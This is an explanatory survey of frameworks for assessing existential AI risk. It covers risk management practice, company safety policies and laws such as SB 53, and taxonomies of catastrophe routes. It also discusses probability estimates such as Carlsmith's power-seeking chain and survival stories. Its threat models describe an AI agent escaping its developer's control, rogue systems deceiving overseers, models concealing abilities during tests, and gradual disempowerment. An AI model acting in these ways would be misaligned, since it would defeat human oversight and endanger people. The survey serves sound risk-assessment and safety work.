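# Frameworks for assessing and reducing existential risk from AI

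## What a risk framework for AI contains

A risk framework for AI sets out how to identify the ways AI could do extreme harm, how to estimate the likelihood of each, which safeguards to require, and who is accountable for the decisions. Companies, researchers and governments write these frameworks. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and frontier developers, the few companies that train those models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, and both California and the European Union had made frameworks part of their rules.

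### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is the possibility of an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), rejects human extinction as too narrow a definition of such a catastrophe. A nuclear war might leave survivors who live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization. An oppressive regime might use technology to control the whole world permanently. In both cases humanity would survive but lose most of what its future could have held.

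Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints, any one of which counts as an existential catastrophe:

- **Human extinction:** no living human remains.
- **Irreversible collapse of civilization:** people survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilization.
- **Permanent loss of human control over humanity's future:** people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have no meaningful influence over where civilization goes and no realistic way to regain it.

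These definitions depend mainly on permanence. A disaster that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive, and a collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable. Handing decisions to AI systems is not a loss of control in this sense as long as people can take the decisions back. Permanence is also very hard to establish. Greaves imagines a dictator who uses AI to take over the world. An observer soon afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but could not know that the regime would last. As one remedy, she explores defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the expected value of the future, however things turn out. The definition is still disputed, partly on ethical grounds. Some views in population ethics do not treat early extinction as enormously bad, though Greaves thinks that people who hold them would probably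 still want a word for outcomes such as a permanent global tyranny.

Catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk and includes any possibility of very large harm. Company policies and laws mostly address catastrophic risk, and they set the bar far below the end of civilization. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

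How much does preventing catastrophes do about existential risk? Sienicki and Sienicki give a decomposition that helps here. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The equation organizes the components of existential risk without assigning numbers to them. It distinguishes safeguards that make catastrophes rarer, which lower P(C), from preparations for survival and recovery, which raise Q. Neither affects the last term, which covers futures in which people gradually lose control of their institutions without a disaster. A rule that counts casualties from a single incident would miss that path. A framework aimed at catastrophic risk can therefore reduce existential risk without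 covering all of it, and anyone judging such a framework should check which terms it doesn't address.

### The four parts of risk management

The nuclear power and aviation industries have managed the risk of disaster for decades. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts their practices to frontier AI and divides them into four parts.

*Risk identification* means finding out what could go wrong. The developer reviews the risks already described in the research literature, then has testers attack the model without a fixed list of dangers, which is called open-ended red teaming. For each serious risk, the developer builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an ability of the AI system could lead to harm. Nuclear engineers use event trees, which run forward from a first failure to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from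 an accident to its possible causes.

*Risk analysis and evaluation* starts from a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk, stated as likelihood and severity, that an actor will accept. In civil aviation, the US regulator sets it at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To apply such a limit day to day, staff need things they can measure, and Campos and colleagues use two. A key risk indicator measures how large a risk is, such as a score on a test of dangerous ability. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. The developer sets thresholds for them in pairs, so that if the model's score on the dangerous ability test reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness. The risk tolerance and the risk threshold together determine how effective the safeguards must be.

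*Risk treatment* means putting safeguards in place and monitoring whether they work. Containment measures protect the model from theft and keep an autonomous model from escaping. Deployment measures, such as input and output filters, limit what users can do with the model. For models that clearly have dangerous abilities, Campos and colleagues add assurance processes, which would supply positive evidence that the model will not cause harm. When they wrote in early 2025, no one had demonstrated a process that gave strong assurance for large language models. The risk that remains after all these measures is called residual risk.

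*Risk governance* sets out who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. A named senior manager is responsible for each risk. A chief risk officer challenges that manager's decisions but does not make them, the board oversees both, and auditors test whether the arrangement works. The company also gives outsiders enough information to judge it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the process differently. It follows the international standard ISO 31000, with stages for planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. To keep the survey manageable, it leaves out communication, monitoring and record-keeping, which the standard treats as part of every stage. Campos and colleagues make governance a separate part because AI has so little regulation and its risk management is so new. That seems right for judging a company's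 framework, since a framework without governance can look complete even when no specific person is responsible for stopping anything.

Suppose a developer plans a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. To identify the risk, biologists and security specialists trace the steps an attacker would have to complete and mark those where the model could help a person who would otherwise fail. To evaluate the risk, the company sets a tolerance, such as a chance of no more than one in 1,000 per year that the model enables an attack with mass casualties. (The figures here are invented.) If the specialists estimate the yearly chance at one in 100 for an unprotected model that passes a given biology test, the safeguards have to cut the risk at least tenfold. Passing the test is the risk indicator. The control indicator might be the share of serious attempts that the safeguards block.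 If risk falls in proportion to the number of attempts that get through, that share must be at least nine in ten. Treatment consists of filters, checks on who is using the model, tight security around the files that contain it, and testers who try to get past all of these. Governance includes an executive who decides on release, a risk officer with no stake in the launch date, auditors who repeat the measurements, and someone with the authority to stop the launch if the safeguards block only seven attempts in ten.

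Real cases have been less tidy than the invented example. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people create biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The result was ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Nobody had a trustworthy figure to put in place of the example's "one in 100". Campos and colleagues concede that drawing numerical links of this kind is still difficult with current methods.

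Aviation became safer partly by learning from its accidents, but AI developers may not be able to do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which otherwise builds on the four-part scheme, gives several reasons. Some harms could be global or irreversible, which leaves no chance to learn from them. Abilities may improve faster than safeguards, models might conceal what they can do during a test, and commercial competition rewards speed. Campos and colleagues add that an aircraft endangers people mainly once it flies, whereas an AI system could slip out of control while its developer is still training it. They therefore want most of the risk work finished before the final training run, when there is still time to build strong security and no pressure from a release date. The four parts still work as a list of questions to answer,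 but without an accident record there is less reason to be confident in the answers.

### Three documents with one name

People use the word "framework" for documents of very different force.

Risk frameworks proposed by scholars, such as those of Campos and colleagues and of Sienicki and Sienicki, are not binding. Sienicki and Sienicki examine, among other things, the gap between what AI systems can do in the world and what developers, governments and technical systems can understand, monitor and interrupt. They say that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the gap can help organize questions but cannot serve as a safety limit. Such frameworks matter when people with more power or a wider readership adopt them. Stelling and colleagues, for example, used the one by Campos and colleagues to assess company policies.

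A developer's policy, or safety framework, is its published account of how it will assess and manage severe risks from its own models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such a policy can govern a company's daily work, and Anthropic says its own pushed staff to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse. The policy does not bind competitors, and unless a law enforces it, the developer can abandon its commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

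A proposed law or treaty has no force until legislators or states adopt it, and many are never adopted. Once adopted, a law binds the unwilling as well as the willing, but only within its jurisdiction and on the matters it names. A treaty binds the states that join, and those states must then bind their own companies. Governments have so far taken smaller steps. In May 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The agreement did not set the thresholds themselves.

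SB 53 requires the large frontier developers it covers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, which makes each company's own policy legally binding. This approach uses the developer's knowledge of its own systems, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is easier to keep than a precise one.

### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic built its September 2023 policy on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in weapons-related biology, the company would apply stricter safeguards. It hoped that other developers would follow and that governments would later draw on the result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks.

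The idea became an international promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and Zhipu.ai, each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary but far-reaching. The companies agreed to say at what point a risk would be intolerable, to assign people and resources to the work, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. More organizations signed later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records, but companies were slower to publish frameworks than to sign. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks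 more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, and Stelling and colleagues counted twelve that December.

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it applies to roughly five to eight companies. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. New York's RAISE Act also calls for published frameworks. Anthropic says that getting such frameworks into law was one of the goals of its first policy.

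### Why safeguards and institutions need each other

Someone has to decide how strict a filter on dangerous biology questions should be, pay for it, keep it running after launch and check whether it still works. The if-then rule of Campos and colleagues requires developers to halt development when safeguards fall short, and only a person with authority can order that, often against a deadline. Campos and colleagues also warn that managers at every level have an incentive to pass good news upward, so leadership may see only a small part of what it needs to know. Independent auditors and protected channels for staff to report problems are meant to counter this. Some safeguards are beyond any single company's means. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND on protecting models from theft by the most capable state attackers, which describes that level of security as "currently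 not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

The people in charge depend just as much on measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. A board that relies on a filter when it approves a release should know how often such attackers get past it. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. But its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed the threshold, so its case to them was weak.

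Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems by cause, which helps show who should act. Where scientists lack consensus, for example on what biology tests prove, researchers need to do more work. Where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, developers and standards bodies have to work out which should change. Where people agree on the right practice but developers still do not follow it, someone needs the power to require it, because no new test will fix the problem.

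## Identifying how AI could cause an existential catastrophe

Risk identification usually starts with a list of dangers, and how an assessor divides the list affects which dangers are included. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a systematic review of the many existing lists, found that they varied widely. It classified the risks both by cause and by the kind of harm that follows. Once a danger is listed, the assessor still has to show how it could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of control, and work out what could stop it along the way.

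### Ways of sorting the dangers

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts these risks into four categories by source. In malicious use, people deliberately cause harm with AI, for example by using it to help develop a pathogen. In an AI race, companies or states deploy unsafe systems, or hand decisions to them, because they fear falling behind. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from a combination of human failings and complex technology, like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control, perhaps because they pursue a flawed objective to an extreme or deceive their overseers.

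The scheme helps with choosing remedies. In 2022, researchers changed an AI system that designed medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The system did what its users asked, so research on making AI follow instructions would not have helped. For cases like this, Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricted access and legal liability. They propose international coordination to address races, and audits to address careless organizations. But real cases can have more than one source. If a company rushes out a model to beat a rival and guards it badly, and terrorists steal it, three of the four sources have contributed. An assessor who classifies the case as malicious use may never examine the company's security.

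Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by who is accountable for the technology. They borrow from the fault trees of safety engineering and ask a series of yes-or-no questions:

- Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
- Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the harm is *bigger than expected*, as when a research prototype leaks from a laboratory.
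- Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, the result is *worse than expected*.
- Did they intend harm? If not, the type is *willful indifference*, as when a company accepts pollution as the price of profit.
- Were they acting for a state? The answer separates *state weaponization* from *criminal weaponization*.

Every harm on the scale of a society falls somewhere in this tree. That alone doesn't make it useful, as Critch and Russell point out: one could also divide harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover everything and teach nothing. Their tree earns its place mostly through the first question. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody had planned it, and no single company had built the thing that failed. An assessor who looks only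 for a culprit or a faulty model would have trouble putting that event on a list at all. (Who deserves moral blame is a further question.)

Neither scheme covers timing in much detail. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends or cripples humanity, from *accumulative* risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares accumulative risks to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but have a large combined effect. In her account, a disturbance in one system spreads through its connections to others, feedback amplifies it, and past a critical threshold the whole network changes state. In her imagined world of 2040, fake media have ruined public debate, attackers use household devices against power grids, governments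 watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these alone, but together they leave it with little capacity to absorb the next shock.

### Tracing a sudden route

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) trace how a listed danger could unfold. For routes that pass through a catastrophe, they use seven steps: a hazardous process, real-world effects, spread, failed intervention, civilization-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and a permanent endpoint. At each step, the assessor must explain what would keep the process going and name the barriers that could stop it. Some steps may happen together, and a route may start partway through the sequence. The table applies the method to an invented example of an AI agent that escapes its developer's control.

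| Step | What would have to happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous process | A research agent pursues an aim its developers never intended, and more computing power would help it succeed | Better training; tests with the tools and permissions the agent will really have |
| Real-world effects | The agent uses its access to act on systems outside the company | Narrow permissions; separate approval for actions that are hard to undo |
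| Spread | Damage passes from one essential service to another, or several fail together because they share a model | Isolated networks; alternative suppliers; manual procedures |
| Failed intervention | Staff notice too late, or cannot stop the agent without cutting off a service people need | Alarms that reach someone with authority; rehearsed shutdowns |
| Catastrophe | Power, communications and food supplies fail across much of the world | Emergency stocks; independent communications |
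| Failed recovery | Survivors cannot rebuild, or cannot regain control of the systems that remain | Preserved knowledge, spare equipment and people who can use them |
| Permanent endpoint | No realistic way back exists | Nothing; the earlier barriers had to hold |

Evidence for one row does not support the rows below it. A test may show that a model can do something dangerous without showing whether it would try or whether its permissions would let it succeed. Research on interdependent networks shows that failures can cascade from one to another, which makes the third row more credible but does not show whether survivors could rebuild. Extinction requires a further mechanism that reaches everyone, including people in remote places who depend little on modern infrastructure. Even if each of the six transitions had a 90% chance of occurring once the previous one had, the full chain would be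 completed only about half the time.

By the same reasoning, a blocked route gives an assessor only limited reassurance, because other routes may remain open. Counting barriers can also mislead. If the alarm, the shutdown procedure and the emergency communications all run over one network, a single failure may disable all three. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want assessors to investigate whether barriers are independent rather than infer this from their number.

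The usual arguments for a sudden AI takeover concentrate on the first row. They draw on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with nearly every goal, so that very different systems might seek both. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that people who make these arguments typically describe extinction as the default outcome once superintelligence exists, without spelling out the physical steps that lead to it. A fair defense is that nobody can say in advance how a far more capable opponent would win, but this assumes that the later barriers would fail, which the assessor was supposed to find out. Someone who accepts this defense has to rely almost entirely on never building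 such a system, or on getting its goals right first.

The barriers that act before a catastrophe make up the control side of Sienicki and Sienicki's capability–control gap, which they write as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap between capability and control cannot be calculated by subtraction because the two have no common unit. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, since the choice of scales would determine the size of the gap and how fast it seemed to grow. Knowing whether the gap is growing would not establish whether a system is safe either, because a growing gap may still be within a comfortable margin and a steady one may have been unsafe from the start. A single score could also improve overall while one route to failure remained unguarded, so assessors do better to set a separate requirement for each kind of failure.

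### Tracing a gradual route

Permanent disempowerment doesn't require a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe a shorter chain of events that leads to it. People transfer authority to AI systems, their own influence erodes, they lose the means of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any sudden jump in AI ability and without any AI system plotting to take power.

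Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Payments for labor make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so an economy that stopped serving people would lose its workers and its customers. They think this dependence is the more important safeguard, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even regimes that committed genocide relied on people and risked collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI can do nearly all the work, this safeguard disappears.

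Authority shifts to AI first because of competition. A company that keeps close human oversight becomes slower and more expensive than rivals that don't. Employers and students stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the change. The barrier to this shift is a rule that reserves some decisions for people and binds every competitor. In a story by Critch and Russell, some companies that keep human workers on principle fall behind.

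Human influence then declines along with human labor. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Redistribution or wide ownership of capital could prevent what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet their basic needs. Neither would prevent relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but direct less and less of the economy. Growth figures would look strong throughout, so an assessor would need other measures, such as the share of important decisions that people can still challenge and overturn.

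In the third step, people lose the ability to reverse the process. In Critch and Russell's story, automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, in a "production web" that no longer needs human input. Auditors cannot follow what the companies do. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot shut it down without severe hardship. The barriers to this step are human expertise, infrastructure that works without the automated systems, and a legal right to replace those systems. The hardest part may be maintaining all of these while they still seem unnecessary.

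Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could be permanent because the systems that might correct one another would all be drifting the same way. Citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, for example, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state. This argument explains well why recovery would be hard, but it is less convincing as proof that recovery could never happen. By the standard of Sienicki and Sienicki, even a very long loss of influence doesn't establish permanence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios that examines both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, identifies another shared assumption in this literature, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, their loss of power would stop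 early.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in a collapse, which people would notice, whereas Kulveit's gradual disempowerment could end in a prosperous society that can no longer choose its own direction.

### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI, and they think poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense. They favor policies that build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose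 restricting powerful models to a few developers because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

Slow adoption is a serious argument against the sudden route to catastrophe, because it gives people time to test systems and keeps untested ones away from power grids. The argument's weak point is its assumption that good behavior in minor jobs predicts good behavior in major ones, which would not hold for a system that could tell them apart and behave differently in each. Misuse can also bypass slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to approve a model.

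The gradual route to catastrophe assumes slow change, so slow change is not an argument against it. The disagreement about this route is over whether close human oversight makes or loses money. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will want control because errors are expensive. Kulveit and colleagues think AI work will become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that companies that stop trying will outcompete the rest. Both could be right in different industries, and the evidence should emerge one industry at a time.

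Some sceptics argue more generally that institutions adapt, as when aviation, medicine and nuclear power developed standards and regulators. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a reason for caution about predictions of doom, but reply that past success shows adaptation is possible, not that it will come in time. They also partly accept the objection that extinction scenarios are science fiction, because some contain far more detail than the evidence supports. But they argue that researchers have studied several of the mechanisms independently, which justifies examining those mechanisms without believing the whole story.

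Other critics object to the focus on existential risk itself. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They argued that its focus on hypothetical dangers ignored the harm AI was already doing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Kasirzadeh recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk, told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider existentially serious.

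Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile the two camps. If manipulation, surveillance and economic shocks weaken a society's ability to survive a crisis, then reducing them now also reduces existential risk. Critch and Russell similarly treat racism, misinformation and election interference as factors that affect humanity's ability to function and survive. This reasoning works well for harms that damage institutions, but Kasirzadeh says that not every social harm has existential implications. A biased hiring system wrongs people whether or not it contributes to a collapse. The reconciliation also doesn't settle how to divide money and staff, since research on controlling a rogue system does little for someone wrongly refused a job by an algorithm.

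### What a fixed list leaves out

Company frameworks mostly cover the same few dangers. According to Chin, frontier developers typically test for three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and sudden loss of control, for which automated AI research is one warning sign. The EU's Code of Practice adds harmful manipulation. These choices are sensible, partly because developers can test a model for the relevant abilities before release.

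Chin describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intended, whether one AI agent or many cause it, and whether the causal path is linear or involves feedback. The three risks that developers usually test for have the same description on five of the seven dimensions. In each, a single capable system causes harm directly, along a fairly linear path. Gradual loss of control, by contrast, is unintentional, involves many agents and develops through feedback. It starts with an AI system that is good at useful work, so a test for dangerous abilities would not detect it.

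Teams also miss combined risks because each looks only at its own category. Chin gives the example of an authoritarian state, strengthened by an AI race, that launches an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. The cyber and weapons teams might each judge their own part manageable, while nobody assesses the two together. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their examples of misuse are only the ones they can foresee. Open-ended red teaming helps find unforeseen risks, but testers who attack one model in a laboratory will not discover what happens when thousands of companies deploy it and their systems interact.

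An assessor can identify more risks by reviewing the same deployment several times with a different question each time, such as who would be accountable if it went wrong, what it would weaken if it continued for ten years, and which other systems would fail with it. Outside evaluators rate companies poorly on this kind of search. No company can observe from its own laboratory how much authority a whole economy has handed over to AI, so a government worried about a gradual route to catastrophe would have to collect that evidence itself.

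## Estimating the risk and setting a limit on it

Once an assessor has identified a route to catastrophe, someone has to judge how likely it is and whether that probability is too high. Past cases can't provide an estimate, because no existential catastrophe has happened. Estimators instead split the question into smaller ones that they feel able to answer, assign each a probability, and combine them. How they split the question affects the result at least as much as the probabilities do.

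### A chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks one version of the danger into six claims about the world by 2070. Carlsmith was then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The claims concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier claims are true, and the last column gives the running product.

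| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
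| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth claims lower the figure most. On the third, Carlsmith expects that a system with no tendency at all to seek power will be very hard to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the system is deceiving its testers. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a very long way from the end of human control. People would then have strong reasons to act, though he is far from certain that they would.

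In May 2022 he raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This figure has no 2070 deadline and is not tied to the six claims, so it can't be compared directly with the 5%, but it shows that he was no less worried than before.

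Carlsmith lists several weaknesses of long chains of claims. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have come true, so they may answer the fourth question as if they were still in today's world. They also hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so an estimator can push the total down by adding steps. To check for this, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the claims were false, for instance if there were no strong incentive to build a dangerous system but somebody built one out of scientific curiosity. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

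The inputs are also uncertain. When he used optimistic and then pessimistic values for every claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

Some reviewers object more to the structure of the argument than to the numbers. A chain like this one lists the things that must go wrong, so each extra item makes disaster look less likely. An estimator could just as easily list the things that must go right. Suppose humanity has four independent protections, each with a 90% chance of holding. The risk is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, if any one of them is enough, but 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, if all four have to hold. Because the same probabilities can give such different results, an estimator has to defend the structure before refining the probabilities.

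### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might come through. They think there are four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
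- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

Each story has its own difficulty. A great deal of money and talent is going into preventing a technical plateau. A ban requires worldwide agreement, but every party gains by continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to hold despite competition over resources and people's plans to control the AI systems. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable any safety mechanism can be.

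Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. With T, C, A and O for the four stories in order, the probability is

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails, given that T failed) × P(A fails, given that T and C failed) × P(O fails, given that T, C and A failed).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They work through several sets of opinions. The table below adds a row at 20% to theirs.

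| Outlook | T | C | A | O | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| 20% for each story | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements about how likely each story is compound into much larger disagreements about the total risk. The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and so estimates a total risk 6,561 times lower.

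Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable, given the difficulties with each story, and that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance, leaving a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk below 5%, this person must believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of saving humanity, which is a lot of confidence to place in two unsolved problems. The argument is useful for checking whether someone's estimates are consistent, because people who dismiss the danger usually haven't said which story they are relying on, or how heavily.

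It is less persuasive as a measurement. The estimate still comes from multiplying the probabilities that each way of surviving fails, so adding a fifth way can lower it. The estimate also cannot be compared directly with the one from the chain of premises. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070, and they include destruction by terrorists who use AI, which his six claims leave out. They do not count a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives. If permanent, such a world would be an existential catastrophe by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition.

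Dependence between the stories can change the result several-fold. The figure of 6.25% is right if each story has a 50% chance even after the earlier ones have failed, but someone can answer "50%" for each story separately without believing this. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with each story having an 80% chance, or hard, with each having a 20% chance. A well-informed person would still answer 50% for any one story, but the chance that all four fail is now half of 0.2⁴ plus half of 0.8⁴, which is 20.6%, more than three times the earlier figure. If all four always succeed or fail together, it is 50%.

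There are good reasons to expect some of this. The race between companies that makes a ban difficult also leaves less time for work on alignment and oversight. Dependence could also run the other way, if rapid progress towards powerful AI frightened governments into a ban they would never have considered during a plateau. The formula allows for either, because every term after the first is conditional, but the estimator has to supply conditional answers. Before asking whether oversight would work, the estimator has to seriously imagine that no scientific barrier has stopped progress, every attempt at a ban has failed, and the systems' goals are bad.

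### Risk models borrowed from engineering

Both schemes rely entirely on judgment. Probabilistic risk assessment, an older engineering method, bases at least some of its inputs on data. Engineers estimate how often each step in an event tree or fault tree occurs, then combine the likelihood with the severity of the outcome. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this logic to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century and treats a US study of reactor safety as the landmark. For example, if a hypothetical reactor's cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 100 when needed, the reactor loses both about once in 10,000 years, as long as no flood or power cut can disable the two together.

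The method assumes that engineers can say beforehand how a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this a poor fit for large language models, which work in open-ended settings, reach their answers in ways that are hard to inspect, and can fail in ways that hide the error, such as by giving a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a modified version. Its assessors work systematically through a wide range of possible hazards, including harms to society as well as technical failures, whereas many assessments cover only a few often-mentioned ones. They also have to allow for abilities that no earlier technology had. This approach helps broaden the narrow lists of dangers that companies tend to use. But it doesn't supply failure rates like those reactor engineers can take from years of operating records,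 so AI assessors usually have to rely on expert opinion instead.

One way to make the opinions less arbitrary is to give different parts of the question to different people, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. For an attack with a biological weapon, one assessor could estimate how much the AI model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage is less able to steer the total towards a convenient answer.

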